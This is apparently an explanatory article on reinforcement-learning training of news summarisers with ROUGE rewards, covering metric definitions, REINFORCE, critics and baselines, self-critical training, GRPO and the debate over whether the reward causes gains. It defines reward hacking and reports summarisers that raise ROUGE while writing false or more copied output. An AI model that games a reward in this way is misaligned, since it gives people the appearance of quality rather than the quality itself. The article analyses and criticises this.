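# Actor-critic reinforcement learning with ROUGE rewards for text summarisation: credit assignment and reward hacking

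## Summaries, ROUGE scores and reinforcement learning

Automatic text summarisation produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main information. Since the mid-2010s, most research systems have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of documents paired with human-written summaries. Researchers usually judge these systems by ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words and phrases a system's summary shares with the human-written one (the "reference summary"). ROUGE takes little computation and nearly every paper reports it, so several groups tried training their models to raise it directly.

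Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a summariser to raise its ROUGE score. The model samples actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Actor-critic methods also train a second model alongside the first to predict how much reward is still to come. Whether a summariser trained this way writes better summaries, or only higher-scoring ones, depends a good deal on how ROUGE is calculated and how credit for the score is divided among the model's individual choices.

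### Two kinds of summary, and the data

An extractive system assembles its summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive system may use words and phrases that the source does not contain. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) notes that extraction is easier, because copying large chunks of text guarantees some minimum of grammar and accuracy, but that only an abstractive system can paraphrase and generalise. Abstractive systems can also misstate the source. One of the paper's simpler abstractive models read an article in which Nigeria's new president promised to thwart criminals who contributed to the country's instability, and wrote that his administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

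*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) treats hybrids as a third category. The most relevant hybrid here is the model in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018). Its extractor picks one sentence from the document at each step, and its abstractor rewrites each picked sentence in shorter form.

Nearly all of this work uses the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a collection of online news articles that was first built as a reading-comprehension test. Its makers took the bullet-point highlights that accompany stories on the two news sites, hid a name in each bullet, and asked a system to fill the gap. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) joined each story's bullets in their original order to form a multi-sentence reference summary. In See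 and colleagues' version, an article averages 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and its summary 56 tokens, or 3.75 sentences, so the summary is on average less than a tenth as long as the article.

Chen and Bansal count 287,227 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing in the standard split. Nallapati and colleagues report 286,817 training pairs, and See and colleagues report 287,226. *Abstractive Summarization Improved by WordNet-based Extractive Sentences* (2018) reports dropping 114 empty articles from those 287,226. These differences are too small to matter much. The dataset also exists in two versions, one with the original text and one in which a code such as "@entity5" replaces each name. This matters more when comparing results, because scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

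Journalists write the highlights for readers in a hurry, so some bullets paraphrase the article and others nearly copy it. *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) includes a CNN story about the first case of the Chikungunya virus in North Carolina. One of the story's three highlights, that the virus is not deadly but can be painful for weeks, appears almost word for word in the article, so an extractive system that selects that sentence scores very well on ROUGE.

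### How ROUGE scores a summary

Lin (2004) introduced the ROUGE scores as a substitute for human judges. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, an annual American comparison of summarisers, would have taken over 3,000 hours of human effort. Lin tested ROUGE by correlating it with scores that human judges had given at earlier conferences. Those judges had rated content coverage, meaning how much of a human-written summary's content also appeared in the system's summary, so ROUGE was meant to approximate something narrower than the overall quality of a summary.

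The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. For one candidate summary and one reference:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

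Recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the candidate, and precision is the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed *n* and looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead: the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words and the candidate *n*, then

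$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}$$

and F1 follows as before.

The reference "police did not arrest the mayor" and the candidate "police did not charge the mayor" each have six words and five pairs of adjacent words. They share five words but only three pairs, "police did", "did not" and "the mayor", because changing "arrest" to "charge" breaks the two pairs containing that word. Their longest common subsequence is "police did not the mayor", which has five words.

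| Score | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

These are high scores for a sentence that reports a different event, a weakness to which a later section returns.

Recall and precision are equal here only because the two sentences have the same length. If the candidate were "police did not arrest the mayor of the town on monday", it would contain all six reference words, so ROUGE-1 recall would be 1.0. Precision would be 6/11, because the second "the" doesn't count as a match, and F1 would fall to 0.71. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone, and for the conference evaluations weighted ROUGE-L so heavily towards recall that precision no longer counted. That worked as long as every system wrote summaries of a fixed length. Nallapati and colleagues say they moved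 to F1 because recall without a length limit unfairly favours long summaries, while a limit has to be chosen for each dataset, which makes results hard to compare. Most later work on CNN/Daily Mail also reports F1. When a model is trained on the score, the choice between recall and F1 also determines whether the model is rewarded for padding its summaries.

ROUGE-L is meant to capture word order. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second. For summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matched words. If a five-word reference sentence shares its first and second words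 with one candidate sentence, and its first, third and fifth with another, four of its five words count as matched.

Papers usually multiply ROUGE scores by 100. See and colleagues report that using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scores 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L, slightly above their best abstractive model (39.53, 17.28 and 36.38). Gains in this literature are often a point or two.

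### Why ROUGE cannot be an ordinary training loss

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters.

The standard loss for text does. At each step the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word $w^*_t$, averaged over the *T* words of the reference:

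$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w^*_t)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that after "police did not" the network gives "charge" a probability of 0.41 and "arrest" 0.39. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability of "arrest" to 0.395, the loss for that word drops from 0.942 to 0.929, and the gradient reflects the improvement.

A small rise in the probability of "arrest" does not change the ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE compares finished texts, and a network that always writes its most probable word still writes "charge", so the score stays at 0.83. The output changes only when "arrest" becomes more probable than "charge", and the score then jumps to 1.0 if the rest of the sentence stays the same. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. The same problem affects an extractor, since it either picks a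 sentence or does not.

Searching directly for the best-scoring output is impractical. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at about 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least 10^40 possible 10-word outputs.

Many systems train with cross-entropy and use ROUGE only for the final evaluation, but minimising cross-entropy is not quite the same as maximising ROUGE. Narayan and colleagues show this for extractive summarisers. News datasets do not label which sentences to extract, so researchers have to derive labels from the reference summary, and each method has a flaw. Labelling each sentence separately by its similarity to the reference marked 12 of the 31 sentences in an article about Chikungunya as correct, far too many for a summary. Searching instead for the set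 of sentences with the highest joint score produced a set of three with an average ROUGE of 59.3, but two of those three alone scored 57.5, and the sixteen best sets all scored at least 50. Cross-entropy training on the top set treats every sentence outside it as a mistake, including sentences that belong to summaries nearly as good.

A second mismatch is in the model's input. A text-generating network takes the previous word as input when it predicts the next one. During training, that word comes from the reference, a practice commonly called "teacher forcing" (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021, *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*). At test time there is no reference, so the network has to continue from its own words. Once it has generated "police did not charge", it has to continue from a beginning that wasn't in its training on this article. The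 next word may be a little worse as a result, and the word after that worse again. Ranzato and colleagues named this problem exposure bias, meaning that the model was trained only on beginnings from the training data and never on its own.

An obvious remedy is to feed the model some of its own words during training. Data as Demonstrator does this, but Ranzato and colleagues find it flawed because the target at each position still comes from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the fifth target word is still "walk", so the method teaches the model to write "walk" twice. Training seems to need a way to let the model write a whole text of its own and then judge it as a whole.

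### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning can train a summarisation model on ROUGE scores without computing their gradient, because it treats each score as a reward given after the summary is generated.

The model being trained is the policy, or actor, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* given the parameters θ. In word-by-word generation, an action is the choice of the next word, and the state is the document together with the words written so far. For an extractor, an action is the choice of a sentence. Chen and Bansal define their extractor's state as the document plus the last sentence it picked, and rely on the network's internal memory for the earlier picks. An episode runs from the first action to the end of the summary. The policy receives rewards during the episode or only at the end, and in this field the reward is usually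 some version of ROUGE.

What an action deserves depends on everything that follows it. The return from step *t* adds up the rewards from that step to the last step *T*, and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Chen and Bansal use a discount factor of γ = 0.95. If an extractor picks three sentences and earns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for them, the return is 0.4 at the third step, 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.58 at the second, and 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.58 = 1.05 at the first. If the only reward were 0.4 at the end, the returns from first step to third would be 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, almost the same for every pick, however good or bad.

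Training aims to maximise the expected return *J*, the average over all the summaries the policy might produce. The difficulty about slopes disappears at this point, and a few lines of algebra show how. Write *p(y)* for the probability that the policy produces summary *y*, and *r(y)* for its score. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p(y) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y)$$

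where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The last step uses the fact that the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. The score *r(y)* never needs differentiating. It only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, which is smooth. And because the final sum weights each summary by its own probability, a program can estimate it by sampling summaries from the policy.

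The log-probability of a whole summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, and an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. That gives the REINFORCE gradient in its step-by-step form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

When γ is below 1, the exact gradient has an extra factor of γ^(t−1) in each term, which practitioners generally leave out. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models by reinforcement learning, Lambert explains that the update for each token is the direction that makes it more likely, scaled by how good the outcome was. This training also reduces exposure bias, since the policy trains on texts it wrote itself.

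The weakness of this approach is that its estimates are noisy. Narayan and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues both estimate the average from a single sampled summary per article, which may score unusually high or low by chance. A network with random parameters also almost never writes a summary that earns any reward, so Ranzato and colleagues start from a model already trained with cross-entropy, and Chen and Bansal do the same for both halves of their system.

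ROUGE rewards make the noise worse because they are never negative. The update reinforces the actions in every sampled summary that has any overlap with the reference, though less strongly for a poor summary than for a good one. The remedy is to replace $G_t$ with $G_t - b(s_t)$, where the baseline $b(s_t)$ is a rough estimate of the expected return.

A toy case shows how a baseline reduces noise. A policy chooses between sentence A, with reward 0.6, and sentence B, with reward 0.4, each with probability one half. Consider the one parameter that raises A's probability at B's expense. A sample of A pushes it up by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a sample of B pushes it down by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The average push of +0.05 is correct, but each sample is far from it, and half the samples push the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the push from A to 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05. B's reward is 0.1 below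 the baseline, so sampling B makes it less likely, which also pushes the parameter up by 0.05. The average is unchanged, as the next section proves in general, and the noise is gone. In real problems, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it entirely.

A baseline can be as simple as the average reward in the current batch of examples. A critic is a more ambitious one: a learned model $b_\phi(s)$, with parameters φ of its own, that tries to predict the expected return from the current state,

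$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

It learns by ordinary regression. After each episode the training program compares the critic's prediction with the return that the policy actually obtained, and adjusts φ to reduce the squared error:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \left(b_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2$$

A critic can give an extractor a high baseline for an article that is easy to summarise and a low one near the end of an episode, when little reward remains.

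The difference between what happened and what the critic expected estimates the advantage. Formally, let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The advantage is how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) \qquad \text{estimated by} \qquad \hat{A}_t = G_t - b_\phi(s_t)$$

An action becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Replacing $G_t$ with $\hat{A}_t$ in the REINFORCE gradient gives the actor-critic update, in which the actor and critic learn together from the same episodes. Chen and Bansal use this version, called Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C).

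Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem arises on a small scale when an extractor picks four sentences and receives a single ROUGE score, because the same score could come from four decent picks or from one excellent pick and three useless ones.

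Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for falls or stays the same. Chen and Bansal call it "gaming the metric", and they worried that word-level reinforcement learning could raise a model's ROUGE score this way while making its summaries less fluent.

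## Training a model word by word, with a critic or a simpler baseline

A model that writes its own sentences takes one action per word. A typical CNN/Daily Mail summary has more than fifty words, each chosen from thousands, and the ROUGE score is computed only after the last one. Without discounting, every word therefore has the same return. Suppose the reference is "police did not arrest the mayor" and the model writes "police did not charge the mayor", which scores 0.83. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for "charge" by 0.83, just as it does for "police" and "mayor". The error eventually averages out, because summaries with "arrest" in that position tend to score higher, but this may take a great many samples. Most methods for word-level training aim to reduce that number.

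### What a baseline can and cannot change

In the earlier toy case, subtracting a baseline removed the noise and left the average gradient alone. The same holds for the average whenever the baseline $b(s)$ depends on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient in state *s* is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

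The first step reuses the log-probability identity from the REINFORCE derivation. The second works because the probabilities of all actions always add to 1. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) gives the same proof with a whole sentence as the action. The baseline can use the document, the words written so far and even the reference summary, since none of these depends on which word the policy picks next.

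So a baseline cannot correct a wrong reward. Suppose the reference is again "police did not arrest the mayor" and the policy chooses between two candidates. "Police did not charge the mayor" reports a different event but has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.83. "Officers made no arrest of the mayor" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only three words with the reference and scores 0.46. With a baseline of 0.65, the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Without a baseline, the update makes whichever candidate the policy sampled more likely, but on average the policy still moves towards the first, and a better baseline only speeds this up.

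### A learned baseline: MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues call their method MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). Its policy is a recurrent network, which stores what it has read and written in a vector called the hidden state. At each step, a linear regression uses this vector to predict the final reward, and this prediction is the baseline. The regression learns by reducing its squared error, as any critic does, but the training program does not pass that error back into the recurrent network. This prevents a feedback loop in which the policy's representation shifts to make its rewards easier to predict.

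The rest of the name refers to the training schedule. After the initial cross-entropy training, the model trains with REINFORCE on the last two or three words of each sequence and with cross-entropy on the words before them. The REINFORCE part then grows backwards in steps until it covers the whole sequence. Mixing the two losses from a random start, without the gradual schedule, did not get training started.

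Ranzato and colleagues used MIXER to train a model to write headlines of about ten words from the first sentence of news articles in the Gigaword collection. The reward was ROUGE-2 recall, and the ROUGE-2 score on the test set rose from 13.01 with cross-entropy to 16.22. They also trained a model on BLEU, a translation score that measures n-gram precision and penalises short outputs. The model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below both the model trained on BLEU (9.32) and the cross-entropy model (8.16). Part of the drop may be because BLEU penalises extra words, unlike ROUGE recall.

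*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) criticises MIXER for crediting every word with the reward of the whole sequence, and reports that MIXER is very sensitive to its schedule and to settings such as the learning rate. It instead proposes Monte Carlo rollouts, in which the program samples completions of a partly written caption, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate how much reward is still to come. This made training faster and more stable, but the program has to generate a lot of extra text because it completes the same caption many times.

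### A critic that values every possible next word

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, went further and trained a second full network as the critic. For each position in the text, it estimates $\hat{Q}(s_t, a)$, the expected return after writing word *a*, for every word in the vocabulary. The actor's gradient then sums over all the words it might have written:

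$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \hat{Q}(s_t, a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the actor has sampled "police did not charge the mayor". At the fourth word, REINFORCE can only adjust the probability of "charge", and it gets no direct signal about "arrest" until the policy samples that word. If the critic gives "arrest" a higher value than "charge" after "police did not", the actor-critic update can raise the probability of "arrest" before the policy has sampled it.

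Bahdanau and colleagues give the critic the reference as an input. The actor must work on new inputs at test time, so it can't have the reference, but the critic is needed only during training.

Training the critic is harder. One option is to fit it to the returns of sampled texts, but these are as noisy for the critic as they are for REINFORCE. Bahdanau and colleagues use temporal-difference learning instead, where the target is the reward for the current word plus the critic's own estimate of what follows:

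$$q_t = r_t + \sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid s_{t+1})\, \hat{Q}'(s_{t+1}, a)$$

A network trained on its own predictions can diverge. The $\hat{Q}'$ in the formula is therefore a target network, a copy of the critic whose parameters slowly follow the critic's own. Training did not work without a slow-moving target. A similar slow copy of the actor, π′, generates the training texts.

The critic also sometimes gave very high values to words the actor almost never picked, and there were too few samples of those words to correct the error. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the critic's values for all words towards their mean, and found that training did not converge without it.

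They also spread the reward over the text. Instead of paying the full score at the end, they score each unfinished text and pay the increase:

$$r_t = R(y_1 \dots y_t) - R(y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

If *R* were ROUGE-1 recall, every word of "police did not charge the mayor" except "charge" would get a reward of 1/6, and "charge" would get 0. The rewards would still add up to the final score of 5/6. Rewarding words this way is a form of reward shaping, and it brought a moderate gain. The theory is covered in a later section.

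### A critic as baseline or as a replacement for the return

A critic can be used in two different ways. When it serves only as a baseline, the actor learns from $G_t - b_\phi(s_t)$, where $G_t$ is a score that a real output received. By the proof above, errors in the critic cannot shift the average gradient and only make the gradient estimates noisier. Chen and Bansal use their critic as a baseline.

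In Bahdanau and colleagues' main method, the critic's estimate replaces the return. This removes much of the noise, because the actor's update no longer depends on the score of one sampled ending. But if the critic overrates a word, the actor learns to write it, whatever reward the metric would have given. One intermediate form, $r_t + b_\phi(s_{t+1}) - b_\phi(s_t)$, uses the real reward for one step and the critic's estimate for everything after it.

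Bahdanau and colleagues tested both uses on correcting text with randomly replaced characters and on two kinds of translation. The results below are for greedy decoding, where the model outputs its most probable word at each step.

| Task and score | Cross-entropy | Critic as baseline | Critic replaces return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, 30 characters, 30% replaced (error rate, lower is better) | 18.40 | 18.16 | 17.31 |
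| German–English, convolutional encoder (BLEU) | 19.33 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, recurrent encoder (BLEU) | 25.82 | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French (BLEU), both critic methods mixed with cross-entropy | 29.33 | 29.83 | 30.85 |

On the small German–English dataset of about 153,000 sentence pairs, the critic did slightly better as a baseline than as a replacement for the return. The paper's explanation is that noisy gradients act as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting the training set too closely. Replacing the return with the critic worked better on the spelling task, which had practically unlimited data, and on the English–French set, which had more than 12 million pairs. The German–English experiment with the convolutional encoder also included a linear baseline like MIXER's, which scored 20.92. Using the stronger critic as the baseline raised the score by another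 1.3 points.

None of this involved summarisation or ROUGE. CNN/Daily Mail has about 287,000 articles, so it is closer in size to the German–English set. That is a weak reason to expect that a simpler baseline would be enough for CNN/Daily Mail.

### Baselines from the model's own outputs

A baseline doesn't have to be learned. The self-critical training that Rennie and colleagues introduced generates two outputs for each input, one by sampling (*y*) and one greedily (*ŷ*), and scores both. The score of the greedy output is the baseline:

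$$\hat{A} = r(y) - r(\hat{y})$$

The greedy output is what the system would produce at test time, so training makes a sample more likely only if it scores higher than that output. The baseline requires generating one extra output per example and adds no parameters. It is also valid under the proof, because the greedy output does not depend on which words the policy samples.

Rennie and colleagues trained image-captioning models with a reward called CIDEr, which compares a caption with several human-written ones. Averaged over four training runs, CIDEr was 110.4 for REINFORCE without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. Adding either baseline helped much more than switching between them. On ROUGE-L the two baselines scored 55.6 and 55.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary for captions because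 training was faster without it and results were as good or better.

They also tried giving each word its own baseline by having the greedy decoder complete the sampled text from that word onwards, but this brought no significant further gain. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) kept the method but changed the baseline function, which lowered the variance of the gradient and improved captioning results.

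In a rough comparison from the same experiments, the choice of reward metric changed CIDEr by up to 26 points and the choice of baseline by about one. On one captioning model, switching from MIXER to self-critical training raised CIDEr from 104.9 to 106.3. When self-critical training rewarded METEOR, another overlap score, instead of CIDEr, CIDEr fell to 80.5, below the cross-entropy model's 90.9. Rewarding ROUGE-L improved on the cross-entropy model, raising ROUGE-L from 52.3 to 55.4 and CIDEr to 97.7.

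Paulus, Xiong and Socher brought self-critical training to news summarisation. Their human evaluation appears in a later section. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) covers self-critical training, REINFORCE and MIXER as ways to train summarisers on ROUGE.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. It is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. GRPO keeps the limit and drops the critic. For a group of *G* outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output *i* is

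$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the output gets this same advantage, as the formula in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) makes explicit. The usual objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

Suppose four sampled summaries of an article have ROUGE scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the scores were 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so a gap of ten ROUGE points between the best and worst summaries counts as much as a gap of fifty. This could be a problem because ROUGE is a rough metric, and a small gap between two summaries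 may not indicate which is better.

The group mean does not strictly meet the condition for a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the output it is compared with. The only effect is a shorter step, since subtracting the full mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other outputs and multiplying the result by (*G* − 1)/*G*. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, gives more weight to articles whose samples all score about the same, so the average gradient is no longer quite that of the expected score.

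When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out this problem for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, and addresses it by storing samples with nonzero advantage until there are enough for an update. Ties should be rarer with ROUGE, which takes many values.

### When a learned critic is still worth its cost

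For large language models, the main argument against a critic is its size. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy when introducing GRPO, the critic-free method it uses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the critic reduces the number of models in memory from three to two. But the textbook adds that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt.

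That is a good trade-off for a summariser trained on ROUGE, because the summaries are short, the score takes almost no compute, and the model can summarise the same article any number of times.

A critic is easier to justify when each sample takes a lot of compute, or when an episode is long and made of distinct steps that deserve different amounts of credit. Search agents have long episodes of this kind, because they alternate between reasoning and search queries before they answer. Under GRPO, a useful query that precedes a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake itself. *CriticSearch* (2025) reintroduces a critic for these agents, which works retrospectively and assigns credit at a finer grain. An extractor's episode is much shorter but also consists of distinct steps, since each sentence it picks can be good or bad independently of the others. This is an argument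 by analogy, though, and there is little direct evidence comparing critics with group averages on summaries.

### Two summarisers called actor-critic

A summariser can be called "actor-critic" without having a critic in the sense used so far. Li, Bing and Lam (2018) describe two critics in *Actor-Critic based Training Framework for Abstractive Summarization*. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is a classifier that reads the source and a summary and outputs the probability that a human wrote the summary. The policy gradient uses this probability as the reward, without subtracting a baseline, so this second critic is a learned reward function. They use ROUGE only to evaluate the results.

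On Gigaword headlines the model scored 36.05 on ROUGE-1 and 17.35 on ROUGE-2, against 35.30 and 16.64 for the strongest earlier system in the comparison. It is less clear how much the classifier contributed to this gain. Training on its reward alone made the summaries worse, so Li and colleagues alternated those updates with cross-entropy updates. The classifier's loss also fell from 0.495 to 0.0066 within two epochs (passes through the training data), which means it gave the correct label a probability of about 0.993. By then nearly every generated summary must have earned a reward close to zero, leaving the policy little to learn from.

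In one example from Li and colleagues, the source sentence was about the president's springer spaniel, Spot, who was old and ailing. A standard model wrote a headline that repeated "spaniel" nine or ten times, and the actor-critic model wrote "us president s springer spaniel becomes new president of the united states". Li and colleagues present the second headline as the better summary, and it is more fluent, but it is false. A classifier that looks for signs of machine writing would penalise the repetition but would not necessarily catch a fluent false statement.

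Chadha and Masoud (2020), in *Deep Reinforced Self-Attention Masks for Abstractive Summarization (DR.SAS)*, use ROUGE as the reward and a learned critic as the baseline. They start from UniLM, a pre-trained language model whose attention mechanism determines how much each input token influences the output. Their policy decides for each token whether UniLM may attend to it or must ignore it, instead of choosing the words of the summary. UniLM then writes the summary, and the summary's ROUGE score is the policy's reward.

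On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.79 to 41.89, ROUGE-2 from 19.01 to 19.22 and ROUGE-L from 38.10 to 39.28. Chadha and Masoud read some of the outputs and found them more extractive than UniLM's. For example, the model's summary of an article about *Game of Thrones* added the writer's comments on the season premiere. Chadha and Masoud attribute this to the reward, since copying details can increase overlap, and acknowledge that the added details may not be essential. This small student project shows a gain in ROUGE and a drift towards copying in the same model, but it had limited computing power and no human ratings, so it is weak evidence on whether the summaries got better or worse.

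### Whether the reward causes the gain

All of these comparisons assume that a model improves because of the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE on a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

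A constant reward gives the model no information about which words are better. The baseline proof shows that its average gradient is zero, but individual updates can still change the model. Suppose the policy gives "charge" a probability of 0.9 and "arrest" 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling "charge" pushes the network's internal score for that word up by 0.1, and sampling "arrest" pushes it down by 0.9. These changes cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. However, nine updates out of ten, on average, raise the score for "charge", and a training run that visits each context only a few times may never sample "arrest".

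As a result, words that were already probable become more probable, whatever their reward, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They suspect this accounts for much of the improvement, since earlier work had found that making a model's distribution peakier can by itself improve its scores.

They also doubt that REINFORCE can correct most of a pretrained model's mistakes. In their simulations, the best word became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

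Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, the model trained on the same collection of translated talks before and during reinforcement learning. In the other, it first trained on a different collection and then had to adapt to the talks. They also used a running average of past rewards as a baseline, which Choshen and colleagues' main experiment had not done. The scores are BLEU.

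| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The reward clearly matters in the new domain, where the constant reward made the distribution peakier than any of the BLEU rewards did but did not improve BLEU. The last row shows minimum risk training, which weights several samples of the same sentence against each other, somewhat as GRPO does. It gave the best results here, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximise the expected reward.

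In the familiar domain, no method gained much more than half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think this may explain the earlier finding, because an informative reward will hardly beat an uninformative one if there is little left to learn from the data.

That is only a partial explanation, because Choshen and colleagues' constant reward raised BLEU by 0.4 points, whereas Kiegeland and Kreutzer's barely raised it even in the familiar domain. The two groups used different data and different ways of estimating the reward, and neither paper shows which difference mattered.

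Most summarisers trained on ROUGE already know the domain when reinforcement learning begins, because they have been trained on the same articles with cross-entropy. A run with a constant reward would be a simple way to check any reported gain. Ranzato and colleagues' main results offer a partial substitute. Their model gained 3.2 points of ROUGE-2 when the reward was ROUGE-2 and about 2.1 points when it was BLEU, so only about one point of the larger gain is specific to ROUGE. Some of the rest is probably still a real response to the reward, since the two metrics overlap. The reward does steer the model, at least in captioning, where training on METEOR lowered CIDEr while training on ROUGE-L raised it. Peakiness alone cannot explain that difference.

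The worry has persisted beyond these methods. *Rewarding the Unlikely* addresses a similar tendency in GRPO, which it calls "distribution sharpening". In translation, the 2019 survey *Neural Machine Translation* concludes that reinforcement learning has trouble improving on strong recent systems, and cites one team whose BLEU gains did not show up when people judged the translations.

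## Training a sentence extractor with actor-critic, step by step

An extractor makes far fewer choices than a model that writes word by word. For a CNN/Daily Mail summary, it picks three or four sentences from a few dozen. Each pick is a complete sentence, so the training program can score it separately. Chen and Bansal's method relies on both facts, and they published their code and a long supplement with the paper, so readers can inspect the whole procedure.

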